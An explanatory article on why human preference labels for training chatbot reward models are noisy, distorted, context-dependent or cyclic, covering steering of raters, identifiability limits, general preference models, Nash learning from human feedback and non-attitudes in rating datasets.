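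Showing people the quantity and training them both worked in the original game. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. People already leaned towards regret without any steering, which left less room for improvement. After switching games, people trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained on partial return, and the researchers suspect fatigue was the reason.

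One reworded question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to draw attention to the change in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret. A developer who rewords a question therefore has to test its effect rather than assume it from the wording.

Outside the first experiment, the groups are tiny. In a group of nine, one person whose match rate rose from 50% to 95% would raise the group's figure by five points. The researchers also excluded many participants, including 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment for poor comprehension or inattention. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

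Steering also usually improved the learned reward function, measured by how often it led to near-optimal driving, but not when the function was trained on partial return. The researchers traced this exception at least partly to missing comparisons between paths that finished early and paths that did not. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind helped.

### Does this only teach people to fit the algorithm?

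A sceptic could say that these interventions produce tidier data by replacing people's judgments with the developer's formula. Some of the paper's figures support this worry. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained on partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. In every experiment that targeted both rules, steering raised the match with partial return more than the match with regret, even though people agreed with partial return less.

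Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express their preferences but not the preferences themselves. Someone whose attitude to money never changes will still give different answers when asked whether a lottery player won and whether the player was wise to buy a ticket. They also considered whether training had only taught people the game's scoring better. They argue that one group should then have fitted both models best, but in the three main experiments each steered group fitted its own target model better than the other groups did.

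This is a good reply for a game in which the experimenters set the score and taught it to everyone, but it is weaker for chatbots, where nobody gives raters a score. Raters whom a developer has trained to ignore tone may be expressing their own preference for accuracy more clearly, or they may be following the developer's preference. The paper cites experiments in which people who thought they were training an AI overrode their own judgment to instil norms they considered desirable. Asking raters afterwards whether they agree with their verdicts is only a partial check, since people sometimes defend choices they never made.

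### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the distortion

Correcting a distortion requires knowing its size, and the labels don't show it. In the opening example, the developer sees only that B wins 73% of the time, and at least three explanations fit that result equally well.

| Explanation | B's real lead over A | Boost from tone | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer B | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Raters are indifferent, and tone sways them | 0 | 1 | 73% |
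| Raters prefer A, and tone misleads them | −1 | 2 | 73% |

Collecting a million more labels would measure the 73% more precisely but would not show which row is correct. This matters because the chatbot should give more answers like B if the first row is correct and fewer if the third is.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which gives what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). The paper proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could be one that ignores its input and always produces the observed behaviour. This holds even if the observer can predict perfectly what the person would do in every situation.

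Scientists often face many explanations for the same data and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Three absurd explanations come out close to the shortest possible, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour:

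- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and fails perfectly.

A sensible account would also have to specify which mistakes people make, when, and how badly. If we flip the signs of both the planner and the reward in such an account, we get a barely longer one in which the person wants the opposite and errs in the opposite way. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones.

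Their example of opposite motives leading to the same action is a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. Examining how Alice reached her decision might reveal her motive, but only if the observer already knew which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob's mood.

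### Ways around the obstacle

People constantly infer what others want, and often agree, so the task can't be hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs, not derivable from observation alone, about which wants are reasonable and what counts as a mistake. A developer can add such assumptions deliberately. For example, raters could compare a confident and a plain version of an answer that differ only in tone, which would measure the effect of tone. Treating that effect as a distortion requires a normative assumption, because some users may enjoy a confident answer.

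The assumptions needn't specify everything. One early method started with an approximately Boltzmann planner and used data to adjust it towards people's actual habits. According to *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), the method improved very little on the plain Boltzmann rule, and its developers blamed the brittleness of their neural network.

Another proposal is to collect several kinds of feedback. Lindner and El-Assady list many besides comparisons, including demonstrations, physical corrections, facial expressions and switching the system off. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, gathering separate datasets with questions aimed at different preference models. In the lottery case, answers based on partial return would show that winning beats losing, and answers based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a poor decision.

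Extra feedback solves the problem only if the developer also assumes something about how the distortions are related. Suppose B leads by 1 when raters compare the answers side by side, but A leads by 1 when they score each answer alone. If B's real lead is d, and the two methods boost B by b₁ and b₂, then d + b₁ = 1 and d + b₂ = −1. The boosts differ by 2, so at least one method distorts the preference. But each method adds one equation and one new unknown, so d could still be anything. To find d, the developer has to assume, for instance, that scoring answers alone doesn't boost either answer. On this view, a preference reversal is evidence of distortion, but it doesn't show which judgment to trust.

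### When a bias helps

A bias can be useful to a developer who models it correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control. They measured how well an observer who knew the person's bias could infer the reward. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds could make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, given enough data and the right amount of bias.

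In their driving example, a far-sighted driver merges between two cars whether or not speed matters much to them, so the merge reveals almost nothing about how much they value speed. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed, and merges normally if they care less. With four equally likely preferences, an observer needs 1.39 nats of information to identify the right one. The behavior of drivers who planned three steps ahead provided 0.70 nats on average, compared with 0.004 for those who planned seven steps ahead.

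The same reasoning applies to comparisons. A rater who never errs always picks the better answer, so their choices show which answer is better but not by how much. A Boltzmann rater errs less often as the gap between the answers widens, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* contains a related result about people who are still learning to choose well. If an observer assumes only that these people's average shortfall from the best choice fades over time, their behaviour reveals their favourite option in each situation but not, in general, how they rank the rest. The observer can estimate how much they value every option if their choices follow the Boltzmann rule.

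These findings don't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Chan and colleagues gave the observer the correct model of the bias. They used simulated people because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function to check the inferences against.

### The cost of the wrong model

In the same simulations, Chan and colleagues tested an observer who wrongly treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers. This observer could do worse than one who ignored their behaviour and kept the initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person headed for a small nearby reward because they couldn't see a larger one further away, and the observer concluded that they didn't much want the larger one. An approximate model of the bias often avoided the worst errors. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength, or who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, usually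 did better than those who assumed Boltzmann choice.

An observer can also misread a person's preferences by being wrong about which options were available. If a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has run out of cashews, an observer who thinks cashews were on the shelf will infer that the shopper prefers peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the most extreme case such a mistake pushes the observer towards the opposite of the person's true reward. Other mistakes of this kind do much less harm, so a designer who is unsure what the options were may be able to choose an assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

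How accurate the model of the rater has to be depends on where its errors fall. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias chosen by an adversary can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model makes the inferred reward more accurate.

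The tone correction is a mild case. If the true boost is 2 and the developer subtracts 1.5, the estimated gap between A and B is off by only 0.5. But if raters prefer B by 1 and tone has no effect, subtracting 2 reverses a genuine preference. Training then magnifies any remaining error.

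## The view that context and cycles belong to what people want

A rater's ranking of answers may change with context. Answers differ in accuracy, clarity, length and other qualities, and which quality matters most can depend on who will read the answer and what the rater is comparing it with. A rater who reverses a preference may therefore be reporting both preferences correctly. Explanations based on random error or distortion assume instead that each rater has one ranking, which the labels capture imperfectly.

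Suppose a rater marks three answers on three qualities:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If the rater picks whichever answer is better on more qualities, A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The three answers have equal total scores, so a reward model that learned those totals would predict an even split on every pair, although this rater always picks the same answer from each pair.

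The intended reader can also change the ranking. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many, perhaps most, comparisons require raters to make judgments that are not basic. A physics student and a five-year-old who ask why the sky is blue need different answers, and a rater who doesn't know who is asking has to guess.

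A developer who accepts that context matters still has to decide which contexts count. A rater has good reason to change a ranking when the answers are meant for a different reader, but not when they appear on the screen in a different order.

A reward model can handle context by taking it as an extra input. Cycles require a bigger change, because no set of scores can represent one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, scores can match the direction of every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Majority preferences can easily form cycles, but the evidence that an individual's preferences do is disputed.

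### Predicting the pair instead of the answer

A general preference model estimates P(y beats y′ | x), the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ for the prompt x. The only condition it must satisfy is antisymmetry:

P(y beats y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ beats y | x)

Nothing in this condition rules out a cycle.

The obvious way to build such a model is to show a language model both answers and ask which is better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that the model's choice then depends on the order of the answers, even after training on shuffled pairs.

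To avoid this, and the cost of comparing every pair, their General Preference Model (GPM) reads each answer only once, as a reward model does, but outputs several numbers instead of one. In the smallest version there are two, a and b, and the score for answer i over answer j is

s(i over j) = a_i b_j − a_j b_i

The logistic function turns s into a win rate. Swapping i and j changes the sign of s, so antisymmetry holds automatically. If b is 1 for every answer, s is a_i − a_j, which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

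The formula can produce a cycle. If a and b are the coordinates of an arrow of length 1, then s is the sine of the angle anticlockwise from i's arrow to j's, so each answer beats those whose arrows are less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from its own. If the arrows for A, B and C are 120 degrees apart in anticlockwise order, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with s = 0.87 and a win rate of 70%.

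Larger versions give each answer k pairs of coordinates, apply the formula to each pair, and add the results with weights that depend on the prompt. A table of scores is "skew-symmetric" if swapping the two answers always reverses the score's sign. Zhang and colleagues prove that enough coordinates can reproduce any such table. In practice they use a small k, which keeps the table's rank low, so the model must explain many comparisons with a few patterns.

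They tested the GPM on four sets of cycles built from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with ratings on several qualities. The GPM predicted 100% of the preferences in each set, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50–63%. Any ranking of three answers in a cycle gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so a model that gives each answer a single score could not have exceeded 67%. This shows that the GPM can learn cycles deliberately built into the data, but not that ordinary preference data contains them.

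On RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better answer in each pair, the GPM scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry 74.9% when both used a language model with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters the gap was smaller, with scores of 91.9% and 90.6%. Since the benchmark treats one answer in each pair as correct and contains no cycles, the GPM's gains may come simply from using more numbers to describe each answer.

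*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes another advantage of a pair model. When the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit, the scores depend on which pairs the raters compared. Suppose raters prefer A to B 88% of the time, B to C 88% and A to C 73%. A developer who collects only comparisons with A will score B 2 points below A and C 1 point below A, and so will rank C above B, although raters prefer B. A pair model would have no data on B against C either, but it would not have to infer the wrong answer from the other two comparisons.

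### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* identifies a weakness in the GPM. With two coordinates per answer, no answer can beat every member of a cycle, because an answer beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and a cycle can't fit within a half-circle. More coordinates help, but for any fixed number there is some cycle that rules out an overall winner. This matters because raters' preferences among three mediocre answers might form a cycle even though the raters agree that a fourth is best.

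The paper's Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) therefore adds an ordinary score r to a GPM term c:

s(i over j) = (r_i − r_j) + c(i over j)

A sufficiently high r lets the fourth answer beat the other three whatever c contains.

For example, win rates of 88% for A over B, 88% for B over C and 73% for A over C correspond to scores of 2, 2 and 1. Averaging each answer's scores against all three answers, with 0 against itself, gives r = 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The differences in r for the same three pairs are 1, 1 and 2. Subtracting these from the scores leaves 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for C over A, which is a pure cycle. Yet the raters' preferences contain no cycle, since A beats both other answers and B beats C. A cyclic part therefore shows only that the score gaps don't add up.

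On synthetic data with one dominant answer and a cycle among three others, HRC learned the dominant answer faster than the GPM and reached higher accuracy. Its advantage on RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four answers, was small. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, HRC scored 57.6%, the best GPM 56.4% and Bradley–Terry 55.9%. With 8 billion parameters, HRC scored 70.95% and the other two about 70.1%.

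Gains of about one point may not mean much here, because removing a constraint on the length of the arrows lowered the larger model's score by 1.0 points in one version and raised it by 0.6 in another. The two parts of the model also did not separate as cleanly as the theory requires, and the researchers acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

### Training without a score

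If answers have no scores, a chatbot can't learn by maximising them. Munos and colleagues propose *Nash learning from human feedback*, which instead looks for a policy that no other policy can beat. A policy is a set of probabilities for the possible answers. The objective is

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where π is the chatbot's policy and π′ is the rival policy that does best against it. This describes a game between two players, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Both players face the same problem, so the best win rate that either can guarantee is 50%.

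Take the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Suppose the chatbot gives these answers with probabilities a, b and c. Its win rates are:

- against a rival that always gives A: 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.7c = 0.5 + 0.2(c − b)
- against a rival that always gives B: 0.7a + 0.5b + 0.3c = 0.5 + 0.2(a − c)
- against a rival that always gives C: 0.3a + 0.7b + 0.5c = 0.5 + 0.2(b − a)

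To guarantee 50%, the chatbot needs c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a. All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so it should give each answer one third of the time. If it always gave A, a rival that always gave C would win 70% of comparisons.

When the cycle is uneven, each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If A's win rate over B rises to 90%, the solution becomes 25% A, 25% B and 50% C. C gains because A now beats B more often and C beats A.

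Munos and colleagues use a nearly even cycle to show how Nash learning differs from RLHF. Three types of people, almost equally common, rank three answers differently. The Nash solution gives each answer close to a third of the time and shifts gradually as the mix of people changes. A chatbot that maximises a fitted score always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in the population can switch it to another.

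If one answer beats every other in majority comparisons, the Nash solution always gives that answer, even if it wins each comparison only 51% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution randomises among answers exactly when there is no such winner, and that, without ties, it then randomises among at least three.

### The third colour

Voting theorists had studied the same solution since the 1960s under the name *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over candidates that no other distribution beats on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves the link with Nash learning and tests it on a small language model that has to name its favourite colour.

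In the simulated population, two people in five rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. When the training data covered only red and blue, both RLHF and a Nash-style method learned to answer "blue" almost every time, matching the 3–2 majority. Adding green to the data changed nobody's preference between red and blue, but the RLHF-trained model switched to "red" with probability near 1, while the Nash-trained model still answered "blue".

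The reason is that RLHF, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, in effect ranks answers by their total votes in head-to-head comparisons, a voting rule called the Borda count. Red gets two votes against blue and five against green, for a total of seven. Blue gets three against each, for a total of six. Red comes out ahead because all five voters prefer it to green. A maximal lottery ignores these totals and picks blue, which beats each of the other colours by three votes to two.

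When a population's preferences formed an even cycle, the lottery-trained model output each colour about 33% of the time. The RLHF-trained model always output "green", which was an arbitrary result of training. A strong drift penalty would reduce this difference.

In the first population, two people in five prefer red to blue, but the lottery never gives them red.

### Learning by self-play

A chatbot has too many possible answers for anyone to solve the game directly, so Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model against itself. The model generates several answers, a preference model or a person compares them, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. One model is enough because two identical players facing each other would make identical updates.

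This guarantees a good average over the course of training, but not a good final model. Suppose a chatbot currently gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, and the win rates in the cycle are again 70%. Answer C wins 55% of comparisons against this mixture and B wins 45%, so training makes C more common. Once C is common enough, B starts winning, and then A. Swamy and colleagues saw this in a simulation with circular preferences about where a robot should stop, where the stopping point moved in full circles as training continued.

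Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, stabilizes training by pitting the current chatbot against a blend of itself and the chatbot that training started from. They prove that in a simplified setting the final policy, not just the average policy, approaches the solution. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also finds a possible stability problem in plain self-play and proposes a different fix.

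In a text summarisation test, a large language model preferred the best Nash-MD version to an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons. Against the same baseline, plain self-play won 49% and training against the fixed starting model won 15%. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair, because the two approaches learned from different models of the raters.

Results on general chatbot benchmarks are mixed. Zhang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares a chatbot's answers with reference answers. In the last round of training, chatbots trained with the GPM had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all four comparisons. But their answers were also longer, which such judges tend to favour, and after a correction for length their win rates were lower in all four.

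In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) got much better results from the same kind of model. They kept three pairs of coordinates separate during training, put them on a common scale so none could dominate, and reduced the weight of any that began to take over. Their length-corrected win rate was 56.5%, against 41.9% for a similar training method with a Bradley–Terry reward, and the answers were shorter. This supports the claim that one score is too crude a summary of quality. It is weaker evidence for cycles, because the safeguards against favouring one quality could help even if every rater's preferences were transitive.

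### Scores that depend on the other options

Models can also keep scores but let each option on offer raise or lower the others' scores, as Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) do in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*. The score of option x is the sum of u_xz, the effect of option z on x, over all the other options on offer, and x's share of choices is proportional to exp(score). With n options, the model has n(n − 1) − 1 free parameters, compared with n − 1 for Luce's rule.

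Suppose A scores 0.5 and B scores 0 when they are the only options, so A gets 62% of choices. Suppose also that adding C, a clumsier version of B, raises B's score by 1.5 and leaves A's unchanged. If C scores −3, B now gets 73% of choices and A gets 27%. Under Luce's rule, adding C could not reverse the order of A and B.

Comparison data can't reveal such effects. In a choice between A and C, only the difference between u_AC and u_CA matters, so adding 2 to both leaves the prediction for that pair unchanged. But when all three options are available, the same change raises A's score to 2.5 and C's to −1, and A gets 72% of choices instead of 27%. Seshadri and colleagues prove that no dataset in which every choice involves the same number of options can identify the model. To learn how a third answer changes the choice, a developer has to show raters sets of different sizes.

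### Scores that depend on the reader

Pitis and colleagues give the reward model a description of the context along with the prompt and the answer. They show that its error on a pair of answers can't exceed its error given the true context plus the change in its prediction when the inferred context is wrong. Developers can therefore work separately on judging answers in a given context and on identifying the context.

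To test the judging part, the researchers had GPT-4 write more than 20,000 examples based on preference reversals. Each pair of answers has one context that favours the first and another that favours the second. For example, of two essays praising pineapple on pizza, one suits a nutrition class and the other suits a business competition. Without the context, every model scored about 50%. With a one-sentence criterion, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model reached 87%, and a version trained on such examples reached 98.5%. In a small check, people agreed with the intended answers at least 95% of the time, though the researchers had deliberately made the examples easy to judge.

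Finding the context is harder. On 1,000 votes from Arena, the trained model matched 77.2% of people's choices with no context, and only 78.1% when GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two answers. It matched 90.9% when GPT-4 was also given the person's choice, but a chatbot doesn't have that information before it answers.

A user's earlier choices may be a better guide. In a simulation with five invented users, the model predicted 53% of choices without a profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 earlier choices, and 80% with the true profile. GPT-4 made the users' choices, so real people may be less predictable.

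### Predicting a spread of scores

When the context is unknown, a model can at least record that it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues' *distributional preference learning* predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. Suppose everyone scores answer A at 0, while half score answer B at 2 and half at −2. Both average 0, but B is riskier. A cautious developer could penalise answers whose scores vary widely.

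Comparisons with other answers reveal the spread. Suppose everyone scores a good answer at 1 and a poor one at −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins 27% of comparisons against the good answer and 73% against the poor one. B wins 39% and 61%, and no single score for B can produce both figures. B's figures are closer to even because its supporters and critics partly offset each other.

Pitis and colleagues object that a spread doesn't determine which answer to give a particular person. It may show that people are divided about B without showing which side the current user is on. If the spreads are normal curves, the model also can't represent cycles, because the answer with the higher average is always preferred more than half the time.

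### Mistaking errors for cycles

A model that can represent cyclic preferences can also infer them where none exist. If a rater has a fixed ranking of three answers but judges each pair wrongly with probability e, the three judgments form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), or 16% when e is 20%. A model flexible enough to fit every judgment would treat these errors as preferences.

Collecting more labels doesn't always help. In the earlier example, random flips turned win rates that fitted Bradley–Terry perfectly into 74%, 74% and 85%. Splitting the flipped rates into a ranking and a cycle gives each pair a cyclic part of about 0.11, however many labels the developer collects.

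Small groups of raters create a similar problem. Liu and colleagues assume that every answer has a fixed value and that each rater's ranking is a random draw based on those values. They prove that with three or more raters, the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. They present this as a limit on reward models, but their raters differ only by chance, so the cycles could equally well be sampling error. If the answers have different values, then with enough raters the majorities would follow those values and the cycles would disappear.

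Experiments confirm that flexibility has drawbacks. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some labels at random, their self-play method did noticeably worse than a reward model on some control tasks, because it had no learned model to average out the errors. Seshadri and colleagues found that a statistical test based on a fully flexible model of choice rejected IIA far too often, even in simulated data where IIA was true. A test based on their own, more restricted model was reliable.

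That result suggests how to answer the objection. A developer can start with a simple model and add cyclic or contextual terms only if they improve predictions for comparisons left out of training. The developer can also repeat the questions. The rater above, who errs 20% of the time, would produce a cycle again on only about one repeat in six, whereas a rater with firm cyclic preferences would do so nearly every time.

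### Whether a chatbot should randomise

Even if the cycles are real, perhaps nobody wants a chatbot that picks among three answers at random. Two people who ask the same medical question could get different advice. In the 70% cycle, whichever answer the chatbot gives, most people would have preferred one of the others.

Swamy and colleagues defend randomising as fairer to a divided population. If half of people prefer one answer and half another, always giving the first leaves the same half dissatisfied. Liu and colleagues add that variety matters most when a prompt asks for an opinion instead of a fact. These are good reasons to randomise when a cycle comes from disagreement between people, but they don't apply when a single user has cyclic preferences, since there is no minority to protect. They also don't justify varying a factual answer.

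Randomising is also a poor substitute for finding out what the user wants. If some users want a short answer and others a detailed one, a chatbot that asks which they need will satisfy more people than one that picks at random.

### The money pump

The classic objection is that cyclic preferences are irrational, and that nobody should build a machine to serve them. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently has A. They will pay a penny to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. They then have A again but are three pennies poorer, and a trader can repeat the process until their money runs out. According to this argument, a developer who finds a cycle should treat it as a mistake and correct it.

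A person who plans ahead can avoid the money pump. Suppose they know that the trader will make these three offers in order and will leave if they refuse one. Working backwards, they can see that if they hold B, they will accept the last trade and end up with A. Accepting the second trade therefore means giving up C for A, and they prefer C, so they will refuse it. They accept only the first trade and pay one penny for something they prefer. This reply depends on the trader leaving, though, and a persistent trader may be harder to resist.

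The pump also needs one person who makes all three trades. When a cycle comes from majority votes, each voter may have a consistent ranking and have made no mistake to correct. But a company that replaces its chatbot whenever a new version wins most comparisons with the old one could still fall into the same trap on the voters' behalf, moving from A to C to B and back to A and paying for training each time. Adopting the Nash mixture prevents this because no replacement would win more than half of comparisons against it.

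Context can also explain why preferences seem inconsistent. Someone may prefer a detailed answer while studying and a short one while cooking. These preferences seem inconsistent only if the description of the options leaves out the situation. No trader could profit from them, because the person would not exchange the short answer for the detailed one while still cooking.

This defence would excuse any inconsistency if used too freely, since every choice happens in slightly different circumstances. Pitis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the context includes which answer the person prefers. Predicting the preference is then trivial, and the only difficulty is finding the context. A context is useful to a reward model only if the developer can identify it before the person chooses and it helps predict what that person will choose next.

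## The view that some answers express no preference

Explanations based on random error, distortion or context all assume that the rater prefers something. A rater may instead have no opinion about which of two answers is better, and pick one only because the task requires it. If so, there is no preference for a developer to recover, however good the model of the rater.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether raters' judgments express anything stable before deciding how to combine them. They accept that raters often have real preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they are concerned about harder judgments, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer about politics is neutral.

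### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions on different occasions, their earlier answers on several issues were only weakly related to their later ones. This suggested that many of them had no opinion on those issues and answered more or less at random. Survey researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results substantially.

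Non-attitudes are easy to confuse with random error. The 68% agreement in the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is what we would expect if people picked their favoured answer 80% of the time on every pair. We would expect the same agreement if they had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Asking twice can't separate these explanations, but asking ten times could. People would give ten identical picks on about 11% of pairs under the first explanation and about 36% under the second.

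The difference matters because extra labels help when raters waver but can't settle a pair on which nobody has a preference. Some AI judges are closer to the coin-tossing pattern. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reran two of them on 29 questions and found that they changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average. They never changed their verdicts on many questions, but their verdicts on others were close to random.

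A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic explains many preference reversals this way. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information about what the person values. Suppose a rater picks answer A when thinking about frankness and B when thinking about tact. If the rater picks A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But the 75% also depends on how the developer asked. If one wording always brings frankness to mind and another always brings tact, the developer could get any figure from 0% to 100% by changing the mix of wordings.

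### A four-way classification

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four categories:

| Category | What the rater is doing | Typical sign | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without a preference | Large swings on content that gives little reason to prefer anything | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a preference from whatever stands out | Judgments that change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
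| Measurement artifact | Misunderstanding the task or not reading carefully | Scores that make no sense, such as high marks for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Reporting a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Similar judgments over time and across wordings | Train on it, and represent disagreement between raters |

The four proposed consistency tests are to repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of presentation, and compare items that involve the same value. A rater can pass all four and still be judging the wrong thing. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both can be consistent, so a developer would need interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to discover the difference.

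Ghafouri and colleagues argue against handling all of this with a flexible error model that has separate error rates for each rater and item, because the categories need different treatment. A developer should discard an answer that contains no information about values, but can still learn from one that depends on the wording if the model accounts for the wording.

### Repeated answers in PRISM

The study's evidence on repeated judgments comes from PRISM, a dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. They scored each answer on an unnumbered slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100.

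Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They classified each case by its content, the quality of the answer, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

| Classification | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
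| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of the conflicts, which the researchers selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Much of the result also follows from how they classified the conflicts. They counted all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another. They acknowledge that this involved judgment, and that a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores as a non-attitude.

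The raters may also have had reasons that the classification missed. At the start of a conversation, PRISM showed up to four models' answers together, so a plain greeting's score could depend on the answers beside it. Later in a conversation, the score for "You're welcome" could depend on whether the advice before it was useful. Later turns also showed two answers from the same model, and if these were identical, some "repeats" may have come from a single screen. Kirk and colleagues note that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

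It is unclear how often such conflicts occur in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues report them in 136 of 683 closely matched pairs (20%), but in a robustness check the count is 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). The higher rate hardly changes as the required match is tightened from loose to exact. If it measured instability, closer matches should produce closer scores, so it may measure something else.

### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

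For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 raters to score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar ones. They found seven pairs and judged three of them to be equivalent requests in different words. On these three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

| Subject of the pair | Scores within 15 points | Scores over 30 points apart | Average scores |
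|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 89% | 5% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 63% | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 58% | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

On the app pair, individual raters often changed their scores a lot, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so a large enough group would still give a stable average. Scores changed by more than 30 points in 22% of cases and by 15 points or less in 63%. If every rater wavered by the same amount, with normally distributed errors, the 22% figure would imply that only about 46% of changes were within 15 points. Most raters therefore seem to have been fairly steady, while a minority swung widely.

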